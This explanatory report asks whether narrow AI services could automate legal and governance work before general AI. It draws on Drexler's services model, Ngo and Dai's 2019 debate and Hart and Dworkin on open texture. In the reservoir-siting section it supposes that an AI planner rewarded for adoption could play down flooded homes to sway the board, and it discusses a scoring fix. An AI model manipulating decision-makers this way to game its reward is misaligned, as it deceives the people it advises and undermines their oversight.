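# Whether narrow AI systems can automate governance and legal work before general AI exists

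## What counts as narrow, general and automated

A narrow AI system handles one bounded kind of task, while general AI would do nearly all human cognitive tasks at human level or better. Courts, government agencies, legislatures and law offices do some work that follows fixed rules, such as calculating a pension, and some that seems to need the ability to reason about any subject, such as advising a government on a technology nobody has seen before. In January 2019, two writers on AI safety leaned toward opposite answers on whether narrow systems could take over most of this work before general AI exists.

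In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, expected AI to develop as many separate services, each delivering a bounded result, rather than as one general agent. Richard Ngo found part of this plausible in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo thought deep learning might keep succeeding wherever training data is plentiful without ever learning to reason in general ways. For example, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as people do. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on philosophy and AI, replied to Drexler that many of the services that would help humanity decide wisely and avoid disaster seem to need high-level general reasoning, while Dai thought narrow problem-solvers would be enough for many of the dangerous services.

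Ngo and Dai could both be right, since Ngo was talking about lawyers and Dai about advice to a whole civilisation. Ngo first predicted services that were limited but superhuman in many ways, and a reader objected that this had been true since computers beat people at arithmetic. Ngo then rewrote the claim to cover replacing people in most cognitively difficult jobs, and added that it would be false if doing those jobs well required abilities close to general AI. Whether legal and government work requires such abilities is an empirical question, but the answer also depends on how one defines "narrow", "automated" and "general".

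### What makes a system narrow

A system can be narrow because of how it is built, trained or deployed, and people who argue about narrow AI often switch between these senses without noticing.

A rules engine is narrow because it can only apply the rules written into it. To build one that calculates housing benefit, programmers turn each condition in the regulations into code (if the household's savings exceed the limit, the award is zero), and the program applies that code to whatever the claimant entered on the form. For systems like this, the answer to the 2019 question is a partial yes. The program can do the whole calculation, but somebody must first write the rule in a form that a machine can apply, and somebody must decide whether two people at one address live together as a couple before that information can be entered on the form.

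A system that is narrow by training learns its behaviour from examples. To build a predictor of reoffending, statisticians fit a formula to the records of thousands of past prisoners, and the formula then turns a new prisoner's age and convictions into a probability. A specialised legal model, meaning a language model that developers have trained further on legal texts or legal tasks, is far larger and less clearly narrow, because the developers usually start from a model with broad training. Ngo's imitation lawyer belongs in this group. Because nobody has to write the rules down, such systems can do work that a rules engine cannot. They are limited by the supply of past cases that resemble the next one, so they seem well suited to forecasting reoffending but poorly suited to the first dispute under a new statute.

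A system can be narrow by deployment even if the model inside it is general-purpose. A general-purpose model is a large language model trained on broad data and usable for many kinds of task, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. A company can put one inside a product with a single purpose. Legal products of this sort add legal search, templates and checks. Lawyers can also use a general-purpose model through ordinary office software. In 2026 the legal-technology newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina pointed readers to a post by Rebecca Fordon about trying Claude for Word, which applies Anthropic's model to Word documents, on a litigator's everyday tasks. A lawyer who revises a brief this way is using the tool for a narrow job, but the same model can also debug software.

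If a general-purpose model deployed for a narrow use counts as narrow, the answer to the 2019 question leans much further towards yes, because the product has whatever ability the model has. But this answers a rather different question. A good brief from such a product is evidence that a general-purpose model can do legal work when its use is restricted, but weak evidence about whether a system trained only on court documents could have written it.

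Ngo and Dai had little reason to draw this distinction, since in January 2019 there was no general-purpose model for a law office to use. The novelist Robin Sloan describes the change in a passage reposted by Willison (2026). Sloan lists landmark systems from the Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognising machine of the 1950s, to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and observes that people trained each one for a particular purpose. People trained language models for a purpose too, but the scale and method of the training made them useful for much more.

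A product can sometimes do more than the model it is built on. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, an essay in an independent newsletter, points out that developers wrap models in harnesses, which select tools and add guardrails and oversight, and that the harness can make the whole system more general than the model inside it. For example, a legal product with access to a database of judgments can answer questions that the model alone would get wrong. So "confined to one product" describes what the customer may use the system for, not how much it can do.

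### How much of the job the machine does

Automation can mean that a machine assists, drafts or decides. A machine assists when a person does the task and the machine supplies parts of it, such as a list of relevant judgments. It drafts when it produces the whole document or a proposed outcome, which a person then checks and signs. It decides when its output takes effect without a person's approval.

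Whether AI drafting saves time depends on how long people take to check and correct the output. Lawyers are tempted to skimp on this checking, and courts have caught some doing so. In a US ruling reprinted by Reason (2025), a judge refused to let a lawyer file further papers about arbitration. The lawyer had used AI to generate the opening brief without sufficiently verifying it, and the judge suggested that this might explain why the brief said so little about arbitration. A reviewer who looked up every case in the brief would still have missed this fault, because it was an omission.

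Made-up citations have also continued to appear. In May 2026, Ars Technica's *Legal fail* described an appeal over a post in a Facebook group about bad dates. The appeal's arguments appeared to rely on fake AI citations, and the lawyers might face sanctions. The firm involved advertises that its predictive modelling raises legal success rates by 35 percent.

Both were nominally cases of drafting for human review. One US federal judge had tried to enforce such review with a 2023 standing order, which required every attorney to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI's language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The order listed form divorces, discovery requests and spotting errors in documents among the good uses of generative AI.

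The line between drafting and deciding is less clear than it sounds. In the 2019 discussion, one reply to Ngo supposed that people would stay in charge of important decisions the way a driver stays in charge of a navigation app, nearly always following the route but checking that it does not lead onto a closed road. Ngo answered that this amounts to the AI acting on its own while a human stands ready to stop it. Ngo also expected efficiency to push people out altogether, because a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the machine's strategic advice. An agency or court can test whether people are still deciding by checking how often reviewers change the outcome and whether they have the time and authority to do so. If reviewers never change anything, however, they may be neglecting the review or the drafts may be very good.

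### Four kinds of work

Law practice and adjudication cover lawyers' work for clients and judges' rulings on it. A typical task is handling a motion to compel arbitration, which asks a court to send a dispute to a private arbitrator. In administration, agencies apply the law to large numbers of individual cases, such as claims for housing benefit. In policy drafting, officials turn an aim into legal text and consider the public's response, for instance by reading comments on a proposed rule. Philosophical and strategic advice concerns what a government should aim for and what its choices might lead to when precedent gives little help. The participants in the 2019 discussion gave the example of judging how disruptive a new technology will be.

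Each kind of work can involve any of the three degrees of automation:

| Kind of work | The machine assists | The machine drafts for review | The machine decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law practice and adjudication | Finds earlier rulings on similar arbitration clauses | Writes the motion, or a proposed ruling on it | Grants or denies the motion |
| Administration | Flags a missing payslip in a benefit claim | Proposes an award for an officer to approve | Issues the award |
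| Policy drafting | Groups public comments by subject | Writes the text of the rule | Puts the rule into force |
| Philosophical and strategic advice | Collects past forecasts about similar technologies | Writes the advice | Chooses the policy |

Entries in the same row can differ greatly. Flagging missing payslips requires no judgment, while software that grants motions would exercise a judge's power. Claims that AI can "do legal work" are often true of one cell but not the one next to it.

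Advice differs from the other tasks because an adviser's job ends with the advice. A machine that drafts it has done the adviser's whole job, and only the client is left to check it. An officer can compare a draft benefit award with the regulations, but a minister who reads a memo on an unprecedented technology has much less to compare it with, which makes review laborious or, at worst, a formality.

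### Whether general AI already exists

The report's question is about the period before general AI exists, but people disagree about whether it already does. As of December 2026, the leading general-purpose models write software, prove mathematical theorems and draft legal documents, and they often work through long tasks as agents, without a person directing each step. Their abilities remain uneven, and people who agree about what the models can do still disagree about whether to call them general AI.

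The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) marked a contrast with narrow AI but never had an agreed threshold. It became popular among computer scientists frustrated by what they saw as the narrowness of their field, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* found limited agreement on what AGI means and no clear way to measure it, and some people regard the term as little more than marketing.

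Those who say that general AI already exists mostly define it by breadth of ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces the central claim to a paper on GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues, who showed the model solving novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Sloan, in *Winter Garden*, holds that generality has arrived and that nobody will ever know exactly when. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that generally intelligent systems already exist "by reasonable standards", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Their opening paragraphs, reposted by Conffab (2026), cite a Turing test in which human judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, more often than they did actual people. That result is striking as a test of conversation, but it has little bearing on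 whether the same model could decide a benefit appeal correctly.

Others accept the label with reservations. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, would judge systems by what they do, and sees expert-level competence across many cognitive tasks, with gaps in between. Duraisamy notes that nobody requires a physicist to make a Nobel-winning discovery to count as intelligent. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, complains that critics keep raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence, though Forrester was declaring that its own definition, published in August 2025, had been met.

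*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a more demanding standard and scores AI systems against it. An AI must match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience, which a clerk uses to learn the habits of a new office.

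The score most relevant to the argument between Ngo and Dai is the one for on-the-spot reasoning, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as solving novel problems that cannot be solved with learned habits and schemas alone. This is close to the general reasoning that Dai thought narrow systems would lack. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 on it and GPT-5 scored 7. The paper has no scores for models later than GPT-5, including the stronger models of 2026.

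Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score does not directly predict automation, because it measures core abilities rather than economically valuable know-how. A system might draft most of a law firm's contracts while scoring well below 100%. The law might also allow only human judges to decide cases, which would exclude even a system that scored 100%.

Ngo's 2019 definition of general AI is the strictest of the group, requiring one unified system that does nearly all cognitive tasks as well as or better than any human. The word "unified" matters because a large enough collection of Drexler's services could together do any task a person can, and would then differ from general AI only in architecture. The 2019 question therefore makes most sense as a question about most of the work, because if narrow systems together did all human cognitive work, general AI would in effect already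 exist.

The relevant evidence also depends on where one sets the bar for general AI. If general AI arrived with language models, the relevant evidence comes from the rules engines and statistical predictors that preceded them, and the legal products of 2026 show what general AI can do. If the bar is a well-educated adult or higher, those products may still predate general AI, and their successes would be evidence that the work can be automated before it exists. They would still not show that Ngo's AI lawyer, trained on court documents and little else, could do the job.

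## The case that specialised systems can do most of the work

A tax office can process millions of returns even though nobody there could do every job, because it divides the work among people who each know one part. If software can take over those parts one at a time, the office can automate most of its work before general AI exists. Drexler makes a similar comparison, and adds that people can learn organic chemistry and financial management in parallel because neither subject depends much on the other.

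### From single services to a full collection

The basic unit of Drexler's model is the service. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a 2019 summary, described a service as delivering bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. These limits apply to the task, so the system can still know a great deal. A translation system turns one text into another and stops, but it may draw on engineering, history and psychology to translate accurately. A system that drafts leases could likewise know a lot about housing and still count as a service. The definition therefore covers systems far more capable than a rules engine, but it also covers general-purpose models that are narrow only in how they are deployed.

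Drexler then applies the idea to AI research itself. To make a new system, researchers pick a problem, define a range of possible designs, set an objective and search for a design that scores well. These are all tasks, so if advances in AI let people automate human tasks bit by bit, they also let people automate AI research bit by bit. The result is a set of services that build other services. They would interpret a client's request, ask about anything unclear, propose and test designs, then monitor and upgrade the finished product. A housing department with a new grant scheme could request a service to run it, and the development services would train a new system or assemble one from existing parts.

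The model also handles novelty this way. People use "intelligent" for both a child's ability to learn and an expert's competence, and Drexler points out that AI developers routinely separate the two. The program that assesses grants can stay fixed until the law changes. The department then replaces it with one built by services that can learn the new scheme.

Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space and services as tiles laid over it, to show how a collection of services could cover every task. Similar tasks lie close together, and a broader service makes a larger tile. A gap between tiles represents tasks that no service yet performs. When someone requests one of these tasks, a development service creates a new service for it, though the first use is slow and expensive. As evidence that dividing work this way is efficient, Drexler cites a 2017 translation system in which a managing component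 sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. The networks developed their specialities during training, without anyone assigning them. The example is good evidence for specialisation but weaker evidence for Drexler's model, because the training process divided the work inside one system and no engineer had to find the divisions.

Drexler counts the collection of services as general AI once it can extend itself to any task, even though no single agent in it has all the abilities. The 2019 question is about the period before that. Drexler makes no assumption about the order in which tasks will be automated, so his model gives no particular reason to expect legal work to be automated early. Shah argues that services are likely to come before a general agent because engineers can usually get a structured system working sooner and with less computing power. But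 Shah also expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one, and Matthew Barnett has since criticised Drexler on similar grounds.

### Splitting a job into questions

Drexler's model needs a way to divide a large job into tasks of the right size. Shah explained this by comparing it to iterated amplification, a proposed method for training AI in which a system breaks a hard question into subquestions, and keeps breaking those down until they are simple enough to answer directly. This produces a tree, and in Drexler's version the leaves are individual services.

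The question of whether a landlord can evict a tenant can be split into three parts: what kind of tenancy it is, whether the landlord gave valid notice, and whether the tenant has a defence. One service reads the lease, a rules engine counts the days of notice, and a search service finds rulings on the defence. None of them understands evictions as a housing lawyer does, but if the question is split correctly and each part is answered correctly, the combined answer may be as good as the lawyer's.

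The position is most plausible when the tree of subquestions is shallow, with only one or two levels between the job and the services. Suppose every question splits into three, each leaf is right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and one wrong leaf makes the final answer wrong. A tree with two levels of splitting has 9 leaves and gives a right answer about 83% of the time. A tree with four levels has 81 leaves and is right about 19% of the time. Real systems can check their own work, so these figures are too pessimistic as forecasts, but they show why a job that splits once or twice is a much better prospect than one that needs a long chain of subquestions. A person can also inspect a shallow tree in reasonable time.

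Shah had no detailed account of how services would handle complex tasks, and relied on the general observation that AI keeps taking on harder ones. Shah also thought that machine learning was very good at learning tasks but very bad at learning explicit reasoning, and that developers would compensate with simulators, data pooled from many copies of a system, and trial and error over many designs. The claim about reasoning has held up less well than the prediction about developers, given that language models now prove theorems. Dai replied that some of the services most important for safety might sit high up in the tree or outside it, and Shah agreed. The equivalent worry for legal work is about the top of the tree, where somebody has to identify which questions decide an eviction case.

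### Siting a reservoir

In January 2026 Drexler restated the model in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, this time basing it on human institutions. When people attempt something ambitious, planning teams generate alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operational units carry out bounded tasks on fixed budgets, and monitors report problems so that the plans can change. A space programme can send spacecraft to the Moon this way even though no single person understands all of it. Drexler proposes using AI systems in each of these roles while people still choose between plans.

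Suppose a regional water authority has to decide where to build a reservoir. Its officials first tell a conversational system what they want, and the system turns this into specifications, such as a minimum daily supply in a dry year, a maximum cost and no loss of protected woodland. Drexler's 2019 account of engineering design also starts by translating between what people say and what a design program can test. Separate narrow services then forecast rainfall and demand, assess the geology of each valley, search the land registry and list the permits that each site would require.

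Several planning systems now produce competing plans. One plan is a cheap dam that would flood a hamlet. Another uses a valley where nobody lives but would require decades of pumping. A third is to repair leaking pipes and build a smaller reservoir later. Separate critic systems check each plan for faults, such as a rainfall forecast that gives too much weight to wet years. Another system, trained to forecast public approval, predicts that people will care more about the hamlet's graveyard than its market value suggests.

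The authority's board then chooses, with AI advisers explaining the trade-offs. Drexler would have the systems present options with their costs, benefits and risks, and drop an option only if another is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. The board would therefore make the choice between cheaper water and an intact hamlet. Drexler expects senior people to keep such choices for themselves, because strategic decisions rarely need machine speed and a system that could decide well could suggest good options just as well.

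If a planning system earns credit only when the board adopts its plan and the plan turns out well, it can raise its score by playing down the number of flooded homes to make adoption more likely. Drexler would instead have developers score how well the plan would do if the board adopted it. The chance of adoption then doesn't affect the score, so the system gains nothing by persuasion. Drexler concedes that the market may undo this, since customers often buy the advice that appeals to them.

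After the vote, specialised systems, each with limited authority and a budget, draft the purchase notices, the environmental statement and the construction contracts. Monitoring services compare the spending, rainfall and water level with the forecasts, and send the plan back to the board if the differences are too large.

Machines do most of the hours of work in this story, and people make the one decision that everybody will remember. The rainfall and land-registry services are plainly narrow, but it is less clear that the planner is. It had to go beyond its instructions to site a reservoir when it suggested mending the pipes, and in his 2026 essay Drexler gives that role to competing generative models without requiring them to be narrow. The story is therefore better read as an account of how to organise AI systems, narrow or not, than as evidence about what a system trained for one task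 can do. Drexler asks what would have to be in place for AI to go well, and does not estimate how likely that is.

Drexler expects AI to get around many obstacles by splitting large jobs into parts that suit it, replacing whole processes, or bypassing organisations that will not adapt. Companies will find it harder to bypass a planning authority than a slow competitor, because only the authority may grant the permit.

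### Legal results without legal understanding

Drexler's model describes how services could fit together, but it does not explain how a system with no grasp of law could do a lawyer's task. Surden (2014), a law professor, explained in *Machine Learning and Law* that if an easily measured feature tends to go along with the answer, a program can use that feature as a proxy without reasoning as a person would. Surden thought many people overlooked the tasks that computers can do this way when they concluded that AI would matter little to lawyers. They had drawn that conclusion because no machine of the time could match lawyers' ability to reason by analogy and solve problems under uncertainty.

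Surden's opening example is the spam filter. A person recognises spam by reading the email, while a filter looks for patterns in emails that people have already flagged. It may find that messages containing "Earn Extra Cash" are more likely than others to be spam, and then count that phrase against new messages. As people flag more emails, the program picks up more such rules of thumb, without understanding what an advertisement is.

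Electronic discovery works on the same principle. Surden's *Artificial Intelligence and Law* (University of Colorado, 2019) describes such systems as "producing intelligent results without intelligence." In a lawsuit, each side may have to search a vast number of files for those that bear on the dispute. Lawyers mark a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns which words, senders and dates go with relevance and ranks the rest. The program may rank a damaging email highly because two particular managers wrote it in the week before a contract was cancelled, whereas a lawyer would recognise it because it reveals a motive. Surden also applies the principle to predicting case outcomes and organising documents.

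The argument shows that a task can require intelligence from a person without requiring it from a machine, which removes the simplest objection to narrow legal AI. It does not show that most legal work is like this, and Surden expressly denied that the technology of 2014 could automate most of what lawyers do. His claim covered a limited set of tasks, some only partly automatable, where a good approximation is enough. This is true of ranking documents, because a lawyer reads the top of the list anyway, but not of court orders, at least for the people they bind.

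*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* extends the idea from single tasks to whole jobs. Ngo suggested that a system trained on enough court records could produce the filing that a competent lawyer would probably have written. Ngo called this one plausible mechanism and gave self-driving cars as another example. If the same thing happened in most professions, Ngo thought, AI could transform society well before it became dangerous in the way that safety researchers usually discuss.

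Ngo goes much further than Surden, because an imitation lawyer has to make hundreds of connected judgements about the same client, while a proxy for relevance has to get only one judgement roughly right. Ngo describes such a lawyer as a possibility, with no trial to report, and doubts in the same essay that many complex tasks divide into separable parts.

### A policy argument and a company's forecast

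Some people favour specialised systems because they fear general AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and argues that governments should prevent anybody from building it. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would cap the computing power used for AI and impose strict liability on developers who combine all three properties. Developers would instead build "Tool AI", which can be very capable but does not combine all three. Aguirre thinks that such tools could transform medicine, speed up research and improve democratic processes, and that people could combine them into larger systems under human oversight.

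If Aguirre is right, a government could refuse general AI and still get most of the benefits. Aguirre argues that this is possible and desirable, but expects nearly the opposite unless governments intervene, warning that AGI may be only a few years away. The tools that would provide these benefits are not all narrow, because a general-purpose model that needs constant supervision lacks the autonomy to count as AGI in Aguirre's sense. Aguirre wants the tools to make experts and institutions more effective without replacing them, so in a court or agency they would mostly assist staff and draft documents.

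Aguirre also says that an AI system can usually learn to reach a goal if people can clearly define the goal or a measure of success. Much administrative work meets this condition. For example, a housing benefit award is correct if it matches what the regulations require, whereas there is no agreed measure of whether a custody arrangement is fair.

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, predicts in *Preparing for Legal Super Intelligence* (Pereyra, 2025) that specialised superintelligent systems will arrive much sooner than general superintelligence, just as self-driving cars came before humanoid robots that can learn to drive. Pereyra, a co-founder of the company, defines legal superintelligence as an autonomous AI that can handle any negotiation, litigation or adjudication at least as well as the top expert in the field. It would negotiate with the other side and adjust its strategy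 in court without human oversight.

Pereyra expects progress towards legal superintelligence in parallel with AGI, which the essay defines as a system better than almost any human at almost any task, though still behind domain experts such as law partners and judges. Legal superintelligence would come before a system better than every human at everything, but that is a much higher bar than general AI, so the forecast does not say that legal AI will come before general AI. Pereyra's machine judge would also have to understand how a new precedent would affect society, which makes it hard to see what is specialised about the system apart from its job.

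Harvey sells legal AI, so it would gain from the belief that specialised legal systems are coming soon and that law firms should not simply wait for general ones. The essay answers questions from clients, tells them that the profession must start preparing, and names Harvey's own team among those who should guide them. The prediction could still be correct, but the essay supports it with little beyond the comparison with cars and AI executives' timelines, which are for general AI.

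### What the position depends on

Specialised systems can do most of the work only if a case can be split into questions that separate systems can answer, and if those answers add up to a decision about the case. Benefit claims look promising because the regulations already list the conditions one by one. In a custody dispute, however, the judge weighs the facts against each other, so the importance of a parent's new job may depend on the answer to every other question.

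Systems that learn from examples also need plentiful records. Courts publish judgments in large numbers, but law firms keep most of their advice confidential, and parties often keep settlement terms private. An imitation lawyer trained on court documents would have many more examples of what lawyers say to judges than of what they tell their clients. Drexler's development services could build a new system on request, but they would still need past cases, a simulator or some other way to tell good performance from bad.

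Finally, hard cases have to be few, and the systems have to recognise them. Drexler expects that it will often be economical for a system to ask a human for advice, but this works only if the system can identify the cases that need it. Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, and 5,000 need judgement that its software lacks. If the software flags exactly those 5,000, officers can decide them and leave the rest to the software. If it gets them wrong without flagging any, officers must review all 100,000 or let the errors stand. Counting cases can also understate the difficulty, because an appeal ruling on one hard case may determine how the agency must treat thousands of easy ones. Hard cases can also be difficult to spot from the paperwork. An eviction claim form, for example, can be filled in correctly while the outcome depends on something the form doesn't cover.

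## The case that the work needs general reasoning

Legal philosophers argued about how the outcome of a case can depend on something the rules don't mention long before anyone tried to automate the law. Their arguments give good reason to doubt that narrow systems can do most legal work, though they apply much more to some kinds of work than to others.

### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids people to take vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought every general word must have a core of standard cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones, which deduction alone cannot settle. A program can deduce that the rule bans the toy car only after somebody has decided that a toy car is a vehicle.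 Hart thought a sound decision on this depends on some idea of what the law ought to be.

Hart later called this feature of law its open texture. He took the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who had used it in 1945 for concepts about the observable world, as *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) recounts. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart gave two reasons why careful drafting cannot remove open texture. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and they have not fully decided what they want until an unforeseen case makes them choose. Whoever banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars, but had not yet chosen between quiet and a child's fun with an electric toy. Hart added that lawmakers could settle every case in advance if the world had a finite number of features and people knew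 every way these could combine.

A programmer can always force an answer, for instance by defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, but that definition would ban the toy car and allow a horse and cart. Hart objected to judges who do the same thing, fixing on a few features of the plain case and ignoring everything else, because it settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

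Roskoshnyi, in *Legal-Technological Unemployment in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls an old debate in which the computer scientist John McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "Nothing". Even if McCarthy was right, Hart's problem remains, because in a borderline case nobody has made the decision yet, so judges have no ready answer to give the computer.

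The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart with the example, retold in Schauer (2008), of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is ordinarily called a vehicle, so it belongs in Hart's core, yet few people would think the rule was meant to keep it out. This case is harder for software than the toy car, because a program might flag an unfamiliar object for human review, but nothing about a truck would trigger a flag.

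Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, disputes that law must work this way. He argues that Hart and his followers were wrong to think both that law necessarily has an open texture beyond that of its language and that legal rules must always allow for unlisted exceptions. If he is right, a legal system could choose to apply its rules literally, and a machine could then do more of the work. But the rules would occasionally ban things they were not meant to cover, such as a war memorial.

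### The murderer's inheritance

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Model of Rules* (1967) that Hart had overlooked the role of principles in hard cases, where the settled rules give no answer or give one that seems plainly wrong. His best-known example is Riggs v. Palmer, an 1889 New York case about a man who murdered his grandfather and then tried to inherit under the grandfather's will. According to a passage from Dworkin in *Ronald Dworkin, RIP* (2013), the court admitted that the statutes on wills, read literally, gave the property to the murderer. It still refused to let him inherit, because of a general maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong.

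A rule states what follows when certain conditions hold. A principle counts in favour of an outcome without dictating it, so a judge must weigh it against other considerations. Principles can come from anywhere in the law. Dworkin wanted judges in hard cases to look for the best justification of their community's legal and political arrangements as a whole, from the constitution to the details of private law. On this view, a dispute about a will can depend on ideas that courts developed for fraud or crime.

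Hart thought that judges in borderline cases must make a choice the law leaves open, while Dworkin thought that the law's own principles could still guide them to an answer. Principles may settle fewer cases than Dworkin hoped. It is hard to think of one that settles whether roller skates are vehicles, and *Dworkin on Hart*, a set of Pomona College course notes, expresses a similar doubt about many of the cases where Hart thought judges needed discretion. The designer of a legal AI system need not take sides, because on either account the judge has to look beyond the conditions listed in the rule.

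Suppose a probate program checks whether the will has a valid signature, whether two witnesses were present and whether each heir is alive. The will in Riggs v. Palmer could have passed every check, but the court refused to let the heir inherit because he had murdered his grandfather. A programmer could then add a check for whether an heir killed the deceased, but it wouldn't settle a case in which the heir watched his grandfather collapse and waited an hour before calling a doctor. Hart noted that courts often avoid following an earlier case by finding a relevant difference from it, and that nobody can list all such differences beforehand. Adding a check after each ruling can therefore still leave later cases uncovered.

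A language model that reads the whole case file has no fixed list of questions, so it would see the murder if a document mentioned it, but it would still have to recognise that the murder matters to the will. Hart shows how hard this can be for anyone who learns from examples. A father takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do the same, and the boy must work out whether it matters that his father used his left hand or put the hat under the seat. The boy manages because he has common sense and some idea of what adults care about. A system trained on thousands of rulings can often use statistics instead, because the irrelevant details vary from case to case while the outcome stays the same, but statistics don't help with a detail that has never come up before.

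### Most cases are easy

Hart himself gave the main reply to these arguments. He wrote that law works largely by guiding people with determinate rules, which do not call for a fresh judgement each time, and that lawyers have very little doubt about what most decided cases stand for. He offered this as an observation and did not count cases, but it is plausible, since people make wills, sell houses and stop at red lights every day without having to settle hard questions about what the rules mean.

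Hart also explained why fixed rules work better in some fields than in others. They work well where one easily identified fact outweighs nearly everything else. The law can forbid killing with a few exceptions, such as self-defence, because little else would make people think a killing acceptable. It can require a particular form for transferring land because having everyone use the same form matters most. Where circumstances vary more, lawmakers use standards such as "reasonable care" or a "fair rate" and leave someone to weigh the considerations in each case later.

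This suggests that open texture would be an occasional problem for a program that handles land transfers but a daily one for a program that decides negligence claims. How much legal work narrow systems can do therefore depends heavily on how much of it resembles land transfer.

### Work that does not come apart

Drexler would handle a complicated case by dividing it among services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo objects that many complex tasks can't be divided this way, and gives writing that essay as an example. Most of the time, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on wide background knowledge, and kept changing as the essay progressed. Ngo could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote about them. A barrister preparing a fraud trial is in much the same position. The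 barrister's theory of what happened determines which emails matter, and an email found just before the trial can change that theory.

Ngo accepts that an intelligent system may have parts, but doubts that the best systems will have parts whose jobs people can specify or even understand. By 2019, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, were already beating systems with human-designed stages. Ngo thought this was because people are not clever enough to know how the best cognitive structures work. If Drexler dropped the requirement that each service has a known task, each lobe of the brain would count as a service too. Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for different jobs. If many services turn out to need the same faculties, merging them into one system that learns new tasks quickly would be more efficient.

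These objections are mostly about which design would outcompete the others, and a public agency may have other priorities. An agency that refuses somebody a benefit usually has to give reasons, so it might prefer a system whose stages officials can inspect to a more accurate one that nobody can follow. The objections also don't rule out a long period in which separate services are good enough, a possibility Ngo thought plausible.

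Ngo's objection about combining services is harder to answer. Even if there is an excellent service for each part of a case, something has to decide which services to use and what to do when their results conflict. Ngo thinks doing this well for an unfamiliar task takes a broad understanding of the world. Shah replied that a service can have broad understanding, but agreed with Ngo that their disagreement depends mainly on how well tasks can be split into parts.

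In a law office, a lawyer could do the combining. The lawyer would supply the general reasoning, and machines would do the work that takes up most of the hours. This saves time only if deciding what to ask takes much less effort than finding the answers, which is true of a routine house purchase but may not be of the fraud trial.

### Whether safeguards arrive after the dangers

Dai's argument concerns a different kind of work, namely advice to governments, or to humanity as a whole, about where technology is taking them. It has four premises and a conclusion:

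1. Advice about how disruptive a new technology will be, or about what to do when people's values conflict, has few past examples to learn from, and those examples may not carry over to new situations.
2. A narrow system would miss whatever is new about the situation, so good advice requires a general reasoner.
3. Many of the services that increase risk only solve technical problems, which narrow systems can do.
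4. Developers will have capable narrow systems before they have a general reasoner.
5. Safeguards that depend on good advice will therefore tend to arrive after the dangers.

Dai presented the conclusion as likely rather than certain, and thought that any forecast of this kind should have very wide error bars.

The first premise came up in the comments on Shah's summary of Drexler. Shah had suggested that it would be fairly easy to add services that consider how disruptive a technology will be, whether a plan closes off future options and what blind spots people have. Dai asked how anyone would build them with so little training data. Shah had no detailed answer then, but later argued in the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Wei Dai, 2019) that technology has the same problem, because real-world experiments yield little data, whereas philosophers have put a lot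 of writing on the internet. Dai guessed that there are at least ten times as many scientific and engineering papers. More importantly, engineers can learn from experiments that they are wrong, and philosophers have no comparable test. Shah conceded this for systems that learn philosophy or technology directly from data.

The premise seems stronger for values than for forecasts. A prediction about a new technology eventually comes true or fails, so people can score forecasters and train systems on the results, although too late to help with that technology. But no event will ever show whether a country was right to put privacy ahead of security.

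If the second premise is right, governments could wait for a general reasoner, but Dai saw little comfort in this because AI would already have created many risky technologies by then. However, the premise leaves out human advisers, who could do the general reasoning themselves and use narrow tools to gather data and model effects. Their advice might come too slowly for a technology that changes every month.

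The third and fourth premises now look weaker. Some powerful technical systems, such as AlphaFold, are narrow, but general-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and discuss ethics. If the same model does both technical work and ethical reasoning, whether dangers or safeguards arrive first depends on which it does better.

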